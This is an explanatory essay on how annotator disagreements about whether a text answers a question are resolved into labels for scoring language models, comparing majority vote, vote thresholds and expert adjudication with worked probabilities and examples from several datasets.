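# Settling disputed answerability labels: majority vote, expert adjudication, latent-class models and soft labels

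## What an answerability label is and why annotators disagree about it

An answerability label records a judgment about whether the information supplied with a question is enough to answer it. Researchers label test items, each made up of a question and some text, and then check whether a language model answers when the text is sufficient and declines to answer when it is not. This skill matters wherever people rely on a model to read for them, whether they need information from a lease, a radiology report or a page of search results. The model misleads users when it guesses at missing information, and leaves them to do the reading themselves when it wrongly reports that information is missing.

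An annotator, who may be a paid crowdworker, a graduate student, a physician or a lawyer, reads the question and the text and makes a sufficiency judgement, which is a decision about whether the text contains enough to answer the question. Test builders often collect several judgements per item, and the judgements often conflict. Suppose a shop's policy reads "Customers may return unopened goods within 30 days of delivery", and the question is "My blender arrived three weeks ago. Can I send it back?" Three of five annotators judge the policy sufficient, since three weeks is less than 30 days. The other two judge it insufficient because the customer hasn't said whether the box is still sealed. The vote share, meaning the proportion of annotators who judged the item answerable, is 0.6. The item is contested, meaning that the annotators did not all agree, and somebody has to turn their five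 judgements into a label that a model's response can be scored against.

### Scoring a response against the label

Once a question has a single label, answerable or unanswerable, a model can either give a definite answer or abstain, for instance by responding that information is missing. The two labels and two kinds of response give four possible outcomes.

| | Model answers | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|
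| **Labelled answerable** | Warranted answer (right or wrong) | Needless abstention |
| **Labelled unanswerable** | Premature conclusion | Correct abstention |

If the blender item is labelled "answerable", the reply "Yes, you have 30 days" counts as a warranted answer, and "I can't tell without knowing whether you opened it" counts as a needless abstention. Under the opposite label, the same replies count as a premature conclusion and a correct abstention, respectively.

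A model can also answer an answerable question wrongly, for example with "No, the limit is 14 days". This reply falls in the same cell as the correct answer, though the error is in reading, not in deciding when to abstain. In *Twin Worlds*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) separate the two by classifying behaviour as answered correctly, answered incorrectly or abstained.

An overall score can hide which kind of error a model makes. In *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, Sinha and McDonald (2026) gave 13 models 614 questions. Physicians had written the questions without seeing the report, so 154 of them have no answer in it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaMA 4 Maverick scored almost the same on the usual measure, at 0.717 and 0.710. That measure gives full marks for a correct abstention, none for a wrong decision about whether to answer,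 and otherwise counts overlapping words. But from the error rates, Sonnet made 18 premature conclusions and 59 needless abstentions, while Maverick made 35 and 28. The difference would matter to a clinician, because a premature conclusion presents a finding that the report does not support, while a needless abstention withholds one that is there. Both counts assume that the physicians' labels are correct.

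Some model responses are hard to classify. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested reasoning models on maths problems with missing or defective conditions. In one case a model invented a $9.99 handling charge and calculated with it, which is easy to recognise as a premature conclusion. In other cases the model reasoned in circles until it hit its length limit, and a response that never reaches a conclusion doesn't fit any cell in the table.

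Hedged replies ("Yes, provided you haven't opened it") are more troublesome because they are common in ordinary use. *MARO* (2026) compares configurations of a question-answering system for Korean policy reports. One configuration refused all ten unanswerable questions in each run, along with 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable ones. Another never gave a plain refusal, and mostly responded to unanswerable questions by acknowledging the gap and then supplying related information. If a hedge counts as an abstention, as it would under the broad definition in *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), the second configuration appears to handle most unanswerable questions correctly. If a hedge counts as an answer, it appears to answer questions it should have refused. Automatic scoring does not remove the difficulty. The abstention verdicts of the system's automated judge matched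 human verdicts on only 45 of 80 unanswerable cases, and those of a set of fixed rules matched on 67.

### What counts as enough

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition of enough information for systems that retrieve documents and pass them to a language model with the user's question. The supplied text, or context, is sufficient if it contains "all the necessary information to provide a definitive answer". It is insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory, or if the question needs specialised knowledge that the context lacks.

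*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) illustrates this with the question of which famous laboratory contained the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error code its name. A passage that places the room at CERN is sufficient, while one about mistyped addresses and moved pages is on topic but insufficient. The CERN story is a legend, but the passage is still sufficient because the definition requires only that the text contain an answer, not that the answer be true.

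The same paper also gives a formal definition, with different wording. A question and its context have sufficient context if and only if some answer is "a plausible answer to the question Q given the information in C". Joren and colleagues worded it this way so that nobody needs to know the true answer to apply the definition, and so that a context containing a false answer can still qualify. But "plausible" is a much weaker word than "definitive", and the two definitions give different labels to one of the paper's own examples.

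The context is a single sentence, "Ali lives in Paris", and the question asks which country Ali lives in. The context is sufficient under the formal definition, because France is a plausible answer. It is insufficient under the informal definition, because Ali might live in Paris, Texas, so the sentence does not give a definitive answer. Joren and colleagues label it insufficient. They then add a sentence in which Ali takes a weekend train from Paris to Marseille, and label the longer context sufficient because it is now "almost certain" that Ali lives in France. But the answer is still not definitive, since a Texan on holiday could take that train, and the inference also requires the reader to know where Marseille is.

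In another example, the question is "What sport does Mia play?", and the context mentions a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. The question as asked has no definitive answer, yet Joren and colleagues call the context sufficient because it has an answer for whichever Mia the asker means. Read literally, then, the "definitive" wording gives the paper's verdict only on Ali, and the "plausible" wording only on Mia. The two verdicts can be reconciled, since someone who asks about Mia presumably knows which Mia she means, whereas the fact missing from Ali's case is what the asker wants to learn. That distinction is reasonable, but an annotator who has only the one-sentence definition is unlikely to arrive at it.

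The paper uses a third wording in its instructions to Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model that did the labelling at scale. Gemini had to judge whether the context was "sufficient to infer the answer". With those instructions and one worked example, it matched the human label on 93% of 115 items.

Since the label describes only the text, a premature conclusion can still be correct. Of the 52 items in that set with insufficient context, GPT-4o answered 12 correctly, and four other models each answered four or five correctly. Joren and colleagues attribute these correct answers to causes such as lucky guesses on yes/no questions and facts the model had memorised.

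### Where the disagreements come from

Some annotators disagree because one of them overlooks the answer. For example, a tenant asks whether she may keep a dog, and the clause on pets is in a schedule about parking in her forty-page lease. One annotator finds it and another does not. Sometimes every annotator misses the answer. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (Asai and Choi, 2020) re-examined 450 questions that annotators had unanimously called unanswerable in Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries paired with Wikipedia pages. For 8% of them, the answer was on the page. Such misses were more common in long documents.

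Annotators who have read every word can also disagree because they apply different standards of proof. If a text says "Priya left the office at six with her umbrella up" and the question is whether it was raining, most people would say yes, but a strict reader would say that the text leaves it open. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, call this "probabilistic enrichment", meaning that readers add what is likely to what the text states. In one of their examples, a speaker remarks that something is absurd and Sir James nods. Of 100 annotators, 63 judged that the text implied Sir James thinks it absurd, 35 that it did not settle the matter, and 2 that it implied the opposite.

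Annotators with legal training also disagree about answerability. In *Question Answering for Privacy Policies*, Ravichander, Black and colleagues (2019) had legal experts look for answers to users' questions in mobile apps' privacy policies. One user asked whether the company used her DNA information in any way other than those specified. Some experts accepted a boilerplate promise to abide by the policy as a sufficient answer, and others did not.

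Annotators also disagree when a question is ambiguous. If a text gives the number of books in a library but not its floor area, "How big is the library?" is answerable only if the asker meant the number of books. In a real example from Ravichander and colleagues, "who can contact me through the app" could be about the app's features, the company's own use of data or other firms' use of it.

Unclear guidelines produce disagreements that look the same in the data. A timetable has a train leaving at 9:40 and a journey time of 2 hours 35 minutes, and the question is when it arrives. If the instructions don't cover arithmetic, some annotators will add the two figures and others will mark the arrival time as missing. Clear guidelines can also have odd effects. Annotators for Natural Questions could mark a question unanswerable when the necessary information lay in more than one paragraph, so a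 page that would satisfy an ordinary reader can still be labelled "unanswerable". Explicit rules can nonetheless improve agreement. When Asai and Choi sorted unanswerable questions by the reason nobody could answer them, they agreed on roughly 70% of cases at first, and on over 90% of new ones after they had discussed the common confusions.

The last source of disagreement is outside knowledge. Suppose a medical note lists warfarin, and the question is whether the patient takes a blood thinner. An annotator will find the answer in the note only if she knows that warfarin is a blood thinner and thinks she may use that knowledge. *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* (2021) reports a similar item from an existing dataset: "Do US Nintendo 64 games work in Australia?" The dataset included a yes/no answer, but its passage about the games never mentions Australia, and later annotators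 marked the question unanswerable.

These sources overlap, and other researchers divide them differently. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a scheme that divides them into sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. Proportions are harder to find. Ravichander and colleagues sampled 100 of their questions and found that the experts agreed on 74. They attributed the other 26 disagreements to different readings of the question in 11 cases, different choices of evidence in 4, different interpretations of the policy in 3, partial answers in 2, and other reasons, including personal views, in 6. Those experts were reading legal documents, and crowd workers reading encyclopedia pages would presumably overlook more. In either setting, the cause cannot be determined from the votes alone. A three-to-two split over the blender could mean that two people were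 careful, that two people were pedantic, or that the guidelines never mentioned unstated conditions.

### Measuring disagreement and settling it

The usual measure of agreement between two annotators is Cohen's kappa, κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the share of items on which they agree and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each assigned labels at random in their own usual proportions. Kappa is 1 when they agree on every item, 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

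The correction for chance can be large. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) had two annotators check whether evidence selected as insufficient to settle a claim really was insufficient. They agreed on 94.8% of cases, but kappa was 0.743 because nearly all of the evidence was insufficient and chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement. In TyDi QA, a multilingual set that Asai and Choi also examined, pairs of annotators agreed on answerability 86.9% of the time. About 58% of its items are unanswerable, which puts chance agreement near 51% and kappa at roughly 0.73, almost the same as in the first project despite raw agreement eight points lower. The same rough calculation for Natural Questions, which had 78.9% raw agreement, gives a kappa of about 0.56.

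In *StepGap* (2026), two trained annotators judged whether the evidence for each step of an argument had a gap. Their agreement was 0.704, and a third, senior annotator decided the cases where they differed. This is expert adjudication, one of four ways to settle a contested item. It sends the item to one or more specialists, whose decision replaces the votes. Majority vote labels the item answerable if more than half of the annotators judged it so. A latent-class model treats the true label as unobserved and infers it from the votes and each annotator's error rates. A soft label keeps the vote share, 0.6 for the blender, instead of a single verdict.

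## The case for counting votes

The blender question received three of five votes for "answerable", so majority vote gives it that label. Anyone who doubts the label can recount the five votes without trusting a specialist's reasoning or a statistical model's assumptions. A critic who prefers a stricter standard can apply it to the same votes and report what changes.

Voting also requires little paid work. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the collection of Google queries and Wikipedia pages, used a pool of about 50 annotators, who took 80 seconds per question on average. At that rate, five judgements per question take less than seven minutes for one question and about 1,740 hours for all 15,672 questions set aside for development and testing. The 307,373 training questions have one judgement each.

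*Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) describes a labelling protocol in which language models vote, but its reasons for choosing a simple majority also apply to human voters. The method is easy to interpret and needs no training data or tuning. Other researchers can also reuse a voting rule with little effort. For example, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), who tested a model on Natural Questions in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, stated the official rule for which questions count as unanswerable in half a sentence of an appendix.

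### Why independent errors cancel

The main argument that votes get labels right is a theorem about juries, published in 1785 by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. It applies to any panel choosing between two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern statement. Suppose that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. Then the probability that the majority is right increases with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1 as the panel grows.

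If three annotators are each independently right 80% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, which cuts the error rate from 20% to about 10%. With five such annotators, the majority is right 94.2% of the time, and with seven, 96.7%.

Two extra annotators can change the verdict only if the existing panel is split by a single vote. In that case the other votes cancel out and one annotator decides. If each annotator is independently right with probability 0.8, the chance that the deciding annotator is wrong and both new annotators are right, which corrects the verdict, is 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.128. The chance that the deciding annotator is right and both new annotators are wrong, which overturns a correct verdict, is 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.032. Corrections are four times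 as likely as new errors, so the larger panel is more accurate.

By the same arithmetic, a majority is less accurate than a single annotator when annotators are usually wrong. If each annotator has only a 40% chance of finding the clause on pets in the tenant's forty-page lease, a majority of three will find it 35% of the time and a majority of five only 32%. The theorem also assumes that annotators err independently, which they don't if, say, the same badly worded guideline misleads them all.

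Panels catch bad labels in practice. For *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?*, annotators re-read yes/no questions that two existing datasets, TyDi QA and BoolQ, presented as answerable. Among the questions that the whole panel saw, a majority judged 17 of 127 from TyDi QA and 48 of 247 from BoolQ unanswerable. One rejected question, "Is Major General Douglas dead?", came with an article about Douglas Haig, the first Earl Haig, but concerned a different man. These proportions probably overstate the errors in the original labels, because the new annotators saw only a passage and the text around it, and some answers may have been elsewhere on the page.

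### Choosing the threshold

The threshold for treating a question as answerable doesn't have to be a majority. Kwiatkowski and colleagues set theirs at two votes out of five. If at least two annotators found a passage that answers the question, a model must return a passage that at least one of the five chose. Otherwise, the model must abstain. A question can therefore count as answerable even if three annotators report that the page has no answer. The researchers chose this threshold partly because, in a smaller study with 25 annotators per question, experts accepted nearly all the answers where at least 40% of annotators had given one.

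*TyDI QA-WANA* (Riley, Shakeri and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinary majority vote of three annotators. Its dataset has 28,197 questions in ten language varieties of western Asia and North Africa, each paired with a Wikipedia article that may or may not contain the answer. One Turkish question asks how many types of acid there are, and the article says that acids fall into two main groups. Two annotators answered "two" and the third found no answer. The scoring procedure discards the third vote, so a model that abstains on this question is counted as abstaining needlessly. The third annotator may have been right, since an article that names two main groups leaves room for minor ones, but the vote sets the label without resolving the disagreement.

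An Azerbaijani question asks when Ukraine adopted its first constitution, but the article mentions only that 28 June is Ukraine's Constitution Day. One annotator answered "28 June" and two found no answer. This time the procedure discards the answer, and a model that gives the same date draws a premature conclusion. The lone annotator's mistake was understandable, and the other two votes corrected it.

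A more lenient scorer could accept either response whenever the annotators disagree, so "two" and "no answer" would both earn credit on the acid question. Riley and colleagues, following the original TyDi QA, reject this because a model could then inflate its score by abstaining. Suppose each annotator independently overlooks an existing answer 20% of the time. At least one of the three will overlook it on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of answerable items, so a model that always abstained would get credit on about half of the questions it should have answered. Under majority vote, it would get credit on about 10%.

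A model can still score well on this dataset by abstaining. In Tajik, 82.7% of the questions have a "no answer" consensus, including the training questions that only one person labelled. If the evaluation questions are similar, a model that never answered would score about 83 out of 100, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 74.2.

*VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses a vote to decide which questions about photographs are unanswerable. Blind people took the photographs with their phones and recorded a spoken question about each one, such as what type of pills it showed. Ten crowdworkers then answered each of 31,173 questions. Their instructions were to reply "Unsuitable Image" if the photograph was too poor to use (for instance, too blurry) and "Unanswerable" if the question could not be answered from the image. A question counts as unanswerable if at least half of its ten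 answers are either of these replies, which is true of 28.63% of the questions.

Adding the two replies together can decide the label. If three people write "Unsuitable Image", two write "Unanswerable" and five name the pills, the question counts as unanswerable, although neither reply alone comes close to half of the votes. The same paper also sorts questions by type of answer, and 34.6% are unanswerable in that breakdown. Labeling each question by its most common answer would produce a higher figure like this one, since four votes for "Unanswerable" are enough when the other six answers all differ. Researchers still train and test models on VizWiz's answerability labels. *Vision And Text Transformer For Predicting Answerability On Visual Question Answering* (2026) uses a later release, in which 27% of the training questions and 32% of the validation questions are unanswerable.

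The VizWiz rule also means that a five-to-five tie makes a question unanswerable. *Know What You Don't Know* (2018), the paper behind the reading test SQuAD 2.0, measures human performance on the test by collecting an average of 4.8 answers per question and taking the majority, but it breaks ties in favour of answering. Both conventions are defensible. A blind person asking about pills would probably rather take another photograph than act on a guess, whereas someone looking up a fact in an encyclopedia may be glad of an answer that half of readers accept.

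The effect of a threshold can be calculated. Suppose a proportion p of the whole annotator pool would judge an item answerable. The test builder draws n annotators at random and labels the item answerable if at least t of them say so. The probability of that label is

P(answerable) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = t to k = n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k annotators from n. For an item with p = 0.4 under the two-of-five rule, it is easiest to subtract the chances of getting no votes or one vote: 1 − 0.6⁵ − 5 × 0.4 × 0.6⁴ = 0.66. The table gives the probability of the label "answerable" for other rules and other values of p.

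| Votes needed for "answerable" | p = 0.2 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two of five** (Natural Questions) | 26% | 66% | 81% | 91% | 99% |
| **Three of five** (majority) | 6% | 32% | 50% | 68% | 94% |
| **Two of three** (Riley and colleagues) | 10% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 90% |
| **Six of ten** (VizWiz) | 1% | 17% | 38% | 63% | 97% |

The Natural Questions and VizWiz rules nearly agree when 80% of the annotator pool finds an item answerable, but differ widely when 40% does. At 40%, the item gets the label "answerable" two times in three under the Natural Questions rule and one time in six under the VizWiz rule. If a model abstains on that item, the abstention will usually count as needless under the first rule and correct under the second.

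The table also shows that votes are only partly reproducible. Recounting the same votes will give the same label, but repeating the survey may not. If 60% of the pool would call the blender item answerable, most of a fresh panel of five will call it unanswerable 32% of the time. With a panel of 25, this would still happen 15% of the time.

### The best response to a two-of-five rule

The threshold also determines when a model ought to answer, if its developer wants the highest score. Suppose she can estimate p for every question in Natural Questions, and suppose that all the annotators who answer a given question choose the same passage. If the model returns that passage, it is right whenever at least two of the five annotators found an answer. If it abstains, it is right whenever none or only one did, which has probability

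(1 − p)⁵ + 5p(1 − p)⁴.

The probability that abstaining is right falls as p rises, from 53% at p = 0.30 to 47% at p = 0.33. It equals one half at p ≈ 0.314, the figure that Kwiatkowski and colleagues give. Above that point, the model is more likely to be right if it answers.

The cut-off is lower than the two-fifths in the rule because the five annotators are a sample, and a question that only a third of the pool considers answerable will often get two votes by chance. A developer who follows the rule closely will therefore build a model that answers some questions that two-thirds of annotators consider unanswerable. With the same assumption about matching answers, the cut-off should be 0.5 under a three-of-five majority and about 0.55 under a six-of-ten rule.

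The cut-off depends slightly on the assumption that everyone who answers picks the same passage. If they divide evenly between two passages, the model may return one that none of the five chose, and the cut-off rises to about 0.34. These figures are all for accuracy, the proportion of the model's responses that are right. A developer maximising some other measure might need a different cut-off.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues use F1 to compare a single annotator with a group. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the answers given that are right, and recall, the share of answerable questions that get a right answer. For questions with 25 judgements each, they set aside five judgements as the reference and combined the other twenty into what they call a "super-annotator". It gives no answer if fewer than eight of the twenty found one, and otherwise gives the most popular answer.

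A single annotator had an F1 of 73.4 and the super-annotator 87.2. Precision rose from 80.4% to 90.0%, and recall rose more, from 67.6% to 84.6%, as one would expect if individual readers often overlook a passage that others find. For short answers, such as a name or a date, F1 rose from 57.5 to 75.7. These gains are good evidence that pooling removes the quirks of individual annotators, but weaker evidence that the pooled answers are correct. The reference votes came from the same pool, so a misunderstanding common to the whole pool would not lower the score.

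### Who voted, and by what margin

The usual objection to majority voting is that it discards information. It gives careless and careful annotators equal weight, and a three-to-two vote produces the same label as a unanimous one.

The first half of the objection is serious when annotators differ a lot in accuracy. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) warns that unweighted voting can do poorly if most workers are inaccurate or if their accuracy varies widely. Suppose two annotators on a panel of five are right 95% of the time and the other three guess at random. The majority is then right about 84% of the time, so the test builder would have done better to use one of the two accurate annotators alone.

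Test builders can reduce this problem before anyone votes. Riley and colleagues made their annotators take a quiz on 21 example questions and repeat it until they scored above 90%. The annotators then labelled practice items until the researchers, who reviewed their work, were satisfied that they understood the task. This screening won't make everyone equally good, but it should keep out people who guess.

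If the remaining annotators are about equally reliable, knowing who cast which vote adds nothing, and the only question is how many votes are enough. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2025) shows when more than half is the right number. It compares majority vote with the best possible rule, which uses the annotators' true error rates and the true proportion of items in each class. In the simplest case, there are two labels, and every annotator has the same error rate, below one half, on both. Majority vote then gives the same label as the best possible rule on every item if and only if the error rate is smaller than the share of items in each class.

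The condition comes from comparing the narrowest possible majority with the odds before anyone votes. If annotators are wrong 20% of the time, a one-vote lead on an odd-sized panel multiplies the odds in favour of the leading label by 0.8/0.2 = 4. When 30% of items are answerable, a one-vote lead for "answerable" raises the odds that an item is answerable from 3 to 7 to 12 to 7, so the majority label is more likely to be correct. When only 10% are answerable, the same lead raises the odds from 1 to 9 to only 4 to 9, so the item is still more likely to be unanswerable and the best rule would overrule the majority.

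For a dataset like VizWiz, where about 29% of questions are unanswerable, the condition therefore allows an error rate of up to 29%. For the Tajik questions the limit is about 17%. (Both figures take the vote-based shares as correct, which is what is in doubt, so they are only a rough guide.)

Annotators probably overlook a sentence that answers the question more often than they find one that isn't there. Purificato and colleagues extend their analysis to such unequal error rates. If all annotators have the same two error rates, the best rule is still to compare the number of votes with a threshold, but the threshold may no longer be half.

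This gives the Natural Questions rule its own justification. Suppose, with invented but plausible figures, that an annotator finds an existing answer 60% of the time and wrongly reports one 5% of the time when there is none. If half of the questions are answerable, the best threshold is two votes out of five, which labels 94.5% of items correctly. A three-of-five majority labels only 84.1% correctly because it misses nearly a third of the answerable questions.

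Purificato and colleagues also tested majority vote on existing crowdsourced datasets, which cover other labelling tasks. On one with 500 items, balanced classes and twenty votes per item, the average annotator was right 64% of the time and the majority 94.2%. Majority vote gave the same label on every item as the researchers' estimate of the best rule. That estimate gives every annotator the same error rates, so the match alone can't show that differences between annotators are unimportant. But two methods that weight annotators individually also scored 94.2%.

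Weighting helped more when items had fewer votes. On a balanced dataset of 4,999 items with five votes each, majority vote was right 88.7% of the time and the best weighted method 91.7%. Most answerability datasets have three to ten votes per item, so this result is probably the better guide to how much accuracy a builder loses by counting every vote equally. The three-point loss matters, but it is small compared with the differences between thresholds in the table above.

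Weighting also has risks, because the weights come from a model of how annotators make mistakes, and that model may be wrong. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) constructs two cases. In one, people who answer at random outnumber the experts, and a latent-class model does better than a vote because it can identify the experts. In the other, each worker is an expert on only one of two types of item. The model gives most of the weight to experts on one type and mislabels items of the other type, while a plain vote still does well. A similar problem could arise on a test that mixes leases with radiology reports, if the annotators who are good at reading one are bad at reading the other.

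A test builder can preserve the margin by publishing the votes along with the label. The public release of Natural Questions includes all five judgements for each of its 7,830 development questions, so anyone can separate the unanimous items from the contested ones. Both kinds still count the same in the headline score. If annotators are independently right 80% of the time and half of the items are answerable, a unanimous panel of five is right 99.9% of the time. The majority in a three-to-two split is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single annotator, and about a quarter of all items would end in such a split.

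## The case for letting experts decide

A three-to-two majority is no more reliable than a single annotator, so a test builder with money for better labels should spend it on the contested items. Expert adjudication does this by giving a specialist only the items on which ordinary annotators disagree.

Suppose three annotators are each independently right 80% of the time and an expert is right 95% of the time. The annotators split two to one on 48% of items, and the majority is right on 80% of those. If the expert decides those items instead, overall accuracy rises from 89.6% to 96.8%, about the same as a majority of seven annotators would achieve. The builder pays for three ordinary judgements per item, plus an expert's judgement on about half of them.

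This calculation assumes that the expert is as accurate on contested items as on the rest. Contested items are probably harder than average for her as well as for the crowd. She improves the labels only if she is right more often than the majority on those items.

Even builders who count votes rely on experts, as Kwiatkowski and colleagues did when they set their two-of-five threshold for Natural Questions.

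### Knowledge the crowd lacks

Suppose a radiology report reads "No acute cardiopulmonary abnormality", and the question is whether the X-ray shows pneumonia. A physician knows that pneumonia is an acute abnormality of the lungs, so the report answers the question with a no. Someone without medical training may see that the report never mentions pneumonia and mark the answer as missing. If only 30% of annotators know enough to see the answer, a larger panel makes the wrong label more likely, as with the overlooked clause on pets. A panel of five will label the item answerable by majority vote 16% of the time, and a panel of 25 only 2% of the time. When the item is wrongly labeled unanswerable, a model that correctly answers "no" is marked down for a premature conclusion.

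Software questions can require just as much knowledge. *Assessing the Answerability of Queries in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduced RaCGEval, a test that pairs a programmer's request with descriptions of three functions from a software library. The model must judge whether the descriptions are enough to write the code. To create unanswerable items, the researchers replaced the function that fulfilled the request with a similar one that supposedly did not. Sometimes the replacement also fulfilled the request, and a labeler would need to know programming to notice.

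Annotators can also all make the same mistake when no special knowledge is needed to correct it. Asai and Choi reported missed answers in Natural Questions and in five languages of TyDi QA, all on questions that every annotator had called unanswerable. Native speakers found an answer on the page for 18% of the Bengali questions they re-examined, 12% of the Telugu, 7% of the Japanese, 4% of the Russian and 1% of the Korean. In some cases, a model had found the answer that annotators missed and lost credit for it.

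These examples support expert review, but the usual procedure sends the expert only contested items, so she never sees a question on which everyone made the same mistake. She can catch those mistakes only if the builder also sends her a sample of the unanimous items.

### Tie-breakers, panels and fresh reviewers

The procedure that takes the least work uses a single tie-breaker. *The TechQA Dataset* (Chakravarti, Castelli and colleagues, 2019) used a version of this for technical-support questions from IBM's user forums. Two annotators looked for the answer to each question in a support document, each unaware that anyone else was doing the same. If at least one of them selected an answer, one of the researchers reviewed the item and could choose between the two answers, shorten one or reject both.

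Most of the annotators had no technical background, so the researchers showed them the forum reply that the asker had accepted. The annotators then only had to match an expert's answer to the document. This is an easy way to use expertise before any dispute arises.

A tie-breaking decision may depend on who makes it. Each researcher on the IBM project reviewed a different set of items, so most decisions had no second opinion. When two of them independently annotated 100 answerable questions, they selected exactly the same text for only 61. They were choosing where an answer begins and ends, and would presumably agree more often on whether a question has an answer at all.

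Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Inference of Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Sparse Context Selection*, give some idea of how much a tie-breaker changes the results. They retrieved ten passages for each of 50 questions from Natural Questions, and three raters from a pool of seven judged whether each passage was relevant. Relevance is closely related to sufficiency but is a looser standard. The passage about mistyped web addresses, for example, is relevant to the room 404 question but doesn't answer it. The raters were unanimous on 351 of the 500 passages. A specialist reviewed the other 149, which added six passages to the total labelled relevant and raised the relevant share from 30% to 31%.

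If those six were the only changes, the specialist upheld the majority on 96% of the contested passages. There could have been more changes, since changes in opposite directions would partly cancel out. The new labels also agreed slightly better with the labels from language models that had rated the same passages, by 1.4 F-score points on average. This is weak evidence that the specialist was right, because models can make the same mistakes as people. The majority seems to have needed little correction, at least on this task.

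A more laborious procedure is to have a panel of experts discuss each contested item until they agree. Kim and colleagues had four programmers label items individually as answerable, partially answerable or unanswerable, then meet to discuss every item they disagreed on. *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies* (Handels, Wolfs and colleagues, 2014) describes a more formal version for diagnosing dementia. Three specialists assessed 11 patients separately, and the researchers locked their answers and listed the discrepancies. The specialists then met with a facilitator, who made sure everyone could speak and pressed them for arguments.

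The specialists' average agreement on the final diagnoses rose from 52% to 94%, but the meeting was meant to produce agreement, so the rise is not evidence that the diagnoses became more accurate. Their average confidence stayed at 85%. The three specialists discussed each disputed case for almost nine minutes, or about 26 minutes of their combined time, compared with 80 seconds per question for a Natural Questions annotator.

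Discussion can also produce a better rule for later items. Asai and Choi's agreement rose from about 70% to over 90% after they had worked through just 100 questions. They were classifying why questions were unanswerable, but the same approach should also help annotators decide whether a question is answerable. They also used what they had learned to write detailed instructions for the native speakers who annotated the other languages. The higher agreement shows that they were applying the same rule, though not that the rule was right.

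The most independent procedure uses reviewers who took no part in the original labelling and has them work out each answer from scratch. *RECON* (2026), a test of how well AI systems reason over long records, used two such reviewers to check 22 questions that human test-takers had got wrong. Each reviewer derived an answer from the same evidence before seeing the official one. They attributed 19 of the misses to the test-takers, judged the other three questions ambiguous, and found no mistakes in the official answers. The reviewers were engineering students from the same pool as the annotators, so they had no extra expertise.

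Kim and colleagues checked their panel by having two more expert programmers label the items without seeing the earlier labels. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of labels, was 0.74 across the panel's labels and the two new sets. If all three sets used the labels in about the same proportions as the published test, any two of them differed on roughly one item in six. That is good agreement for a three-way choice, but a different panel would have produced a somewhat different test.

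The procedures leave different records of dissent. A tie-breaker leaves the original votes and one overriding decision. A panel leaves a unanimous label, which looks the same whether the experts agreed at once or argued first. Fresh reviewers leave a second set of labels to compare with the first. In each case, unless the builder publishes the earlier judgements, readers can't see the dissent or even tell which items were contested.

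### What discussion corrects

The most detailed comparison of voting and discussion comes from eye medicine. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had three retina specialists grade photographs for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The specialists first graded each image alone on a five-point scale from no disease to the most severe form. They then discussed each disagreement until they reached a consensus.

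The consensus differed from the specialists' majority vote on 113 of the 1,813 usable images (6%), and was more severe in 97 of those. By consensus, the panel found moderate or worse disease in 210 images. The specialists' majority vote had missed 25 of these (11.9%), and had graded 22 of those as showing no disease. A majority vote of three general ophthalmologists, who graded the same images separately, missed 34. On these figures, discussion made more difference than the specialists' extra training.

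The comparison is biased towards discussion, because Krause and colleagues treated the consensus as correct and had no independent test of the patients' eyes. But more than half of the changes involved questions that careful readers can usually settle once somebody points to the relevant mark. When a specialist reviewed the 193 differences between the ophthalmologists' majority and the consensus, 36% came from missed microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels. Another 20% were disputes about whether a mark was a lesion or an artifact, such as dust on the lens.

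Discussion also revealed that the specialists had been using different rules. Some counted fatty deposits as a sign of swelling if they lay within two optic-disc widths of the centre of the retina, while the protocol's limit was one. The panel reassessed the affected images, whereas a vote would have mixed the two rules without anyone knowing. Discussion got everyone to apply the same rule, but somebody still had to choose which one, and the researchers had chosen the two-width rule for a separate set of images used to adjust their model.

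Both benefits should carry over to answerability. An annotator who overlooks the clause on pets in a lease will probably accept it when a colleague quotes it, and a panel that argues about Priya's umbrella will discover that its members have different standards of proof. But a microaneurysm is present or absent whatever the graders think, while two people can read the same sentence about the umbrella and disagree only about how much proof to demand.

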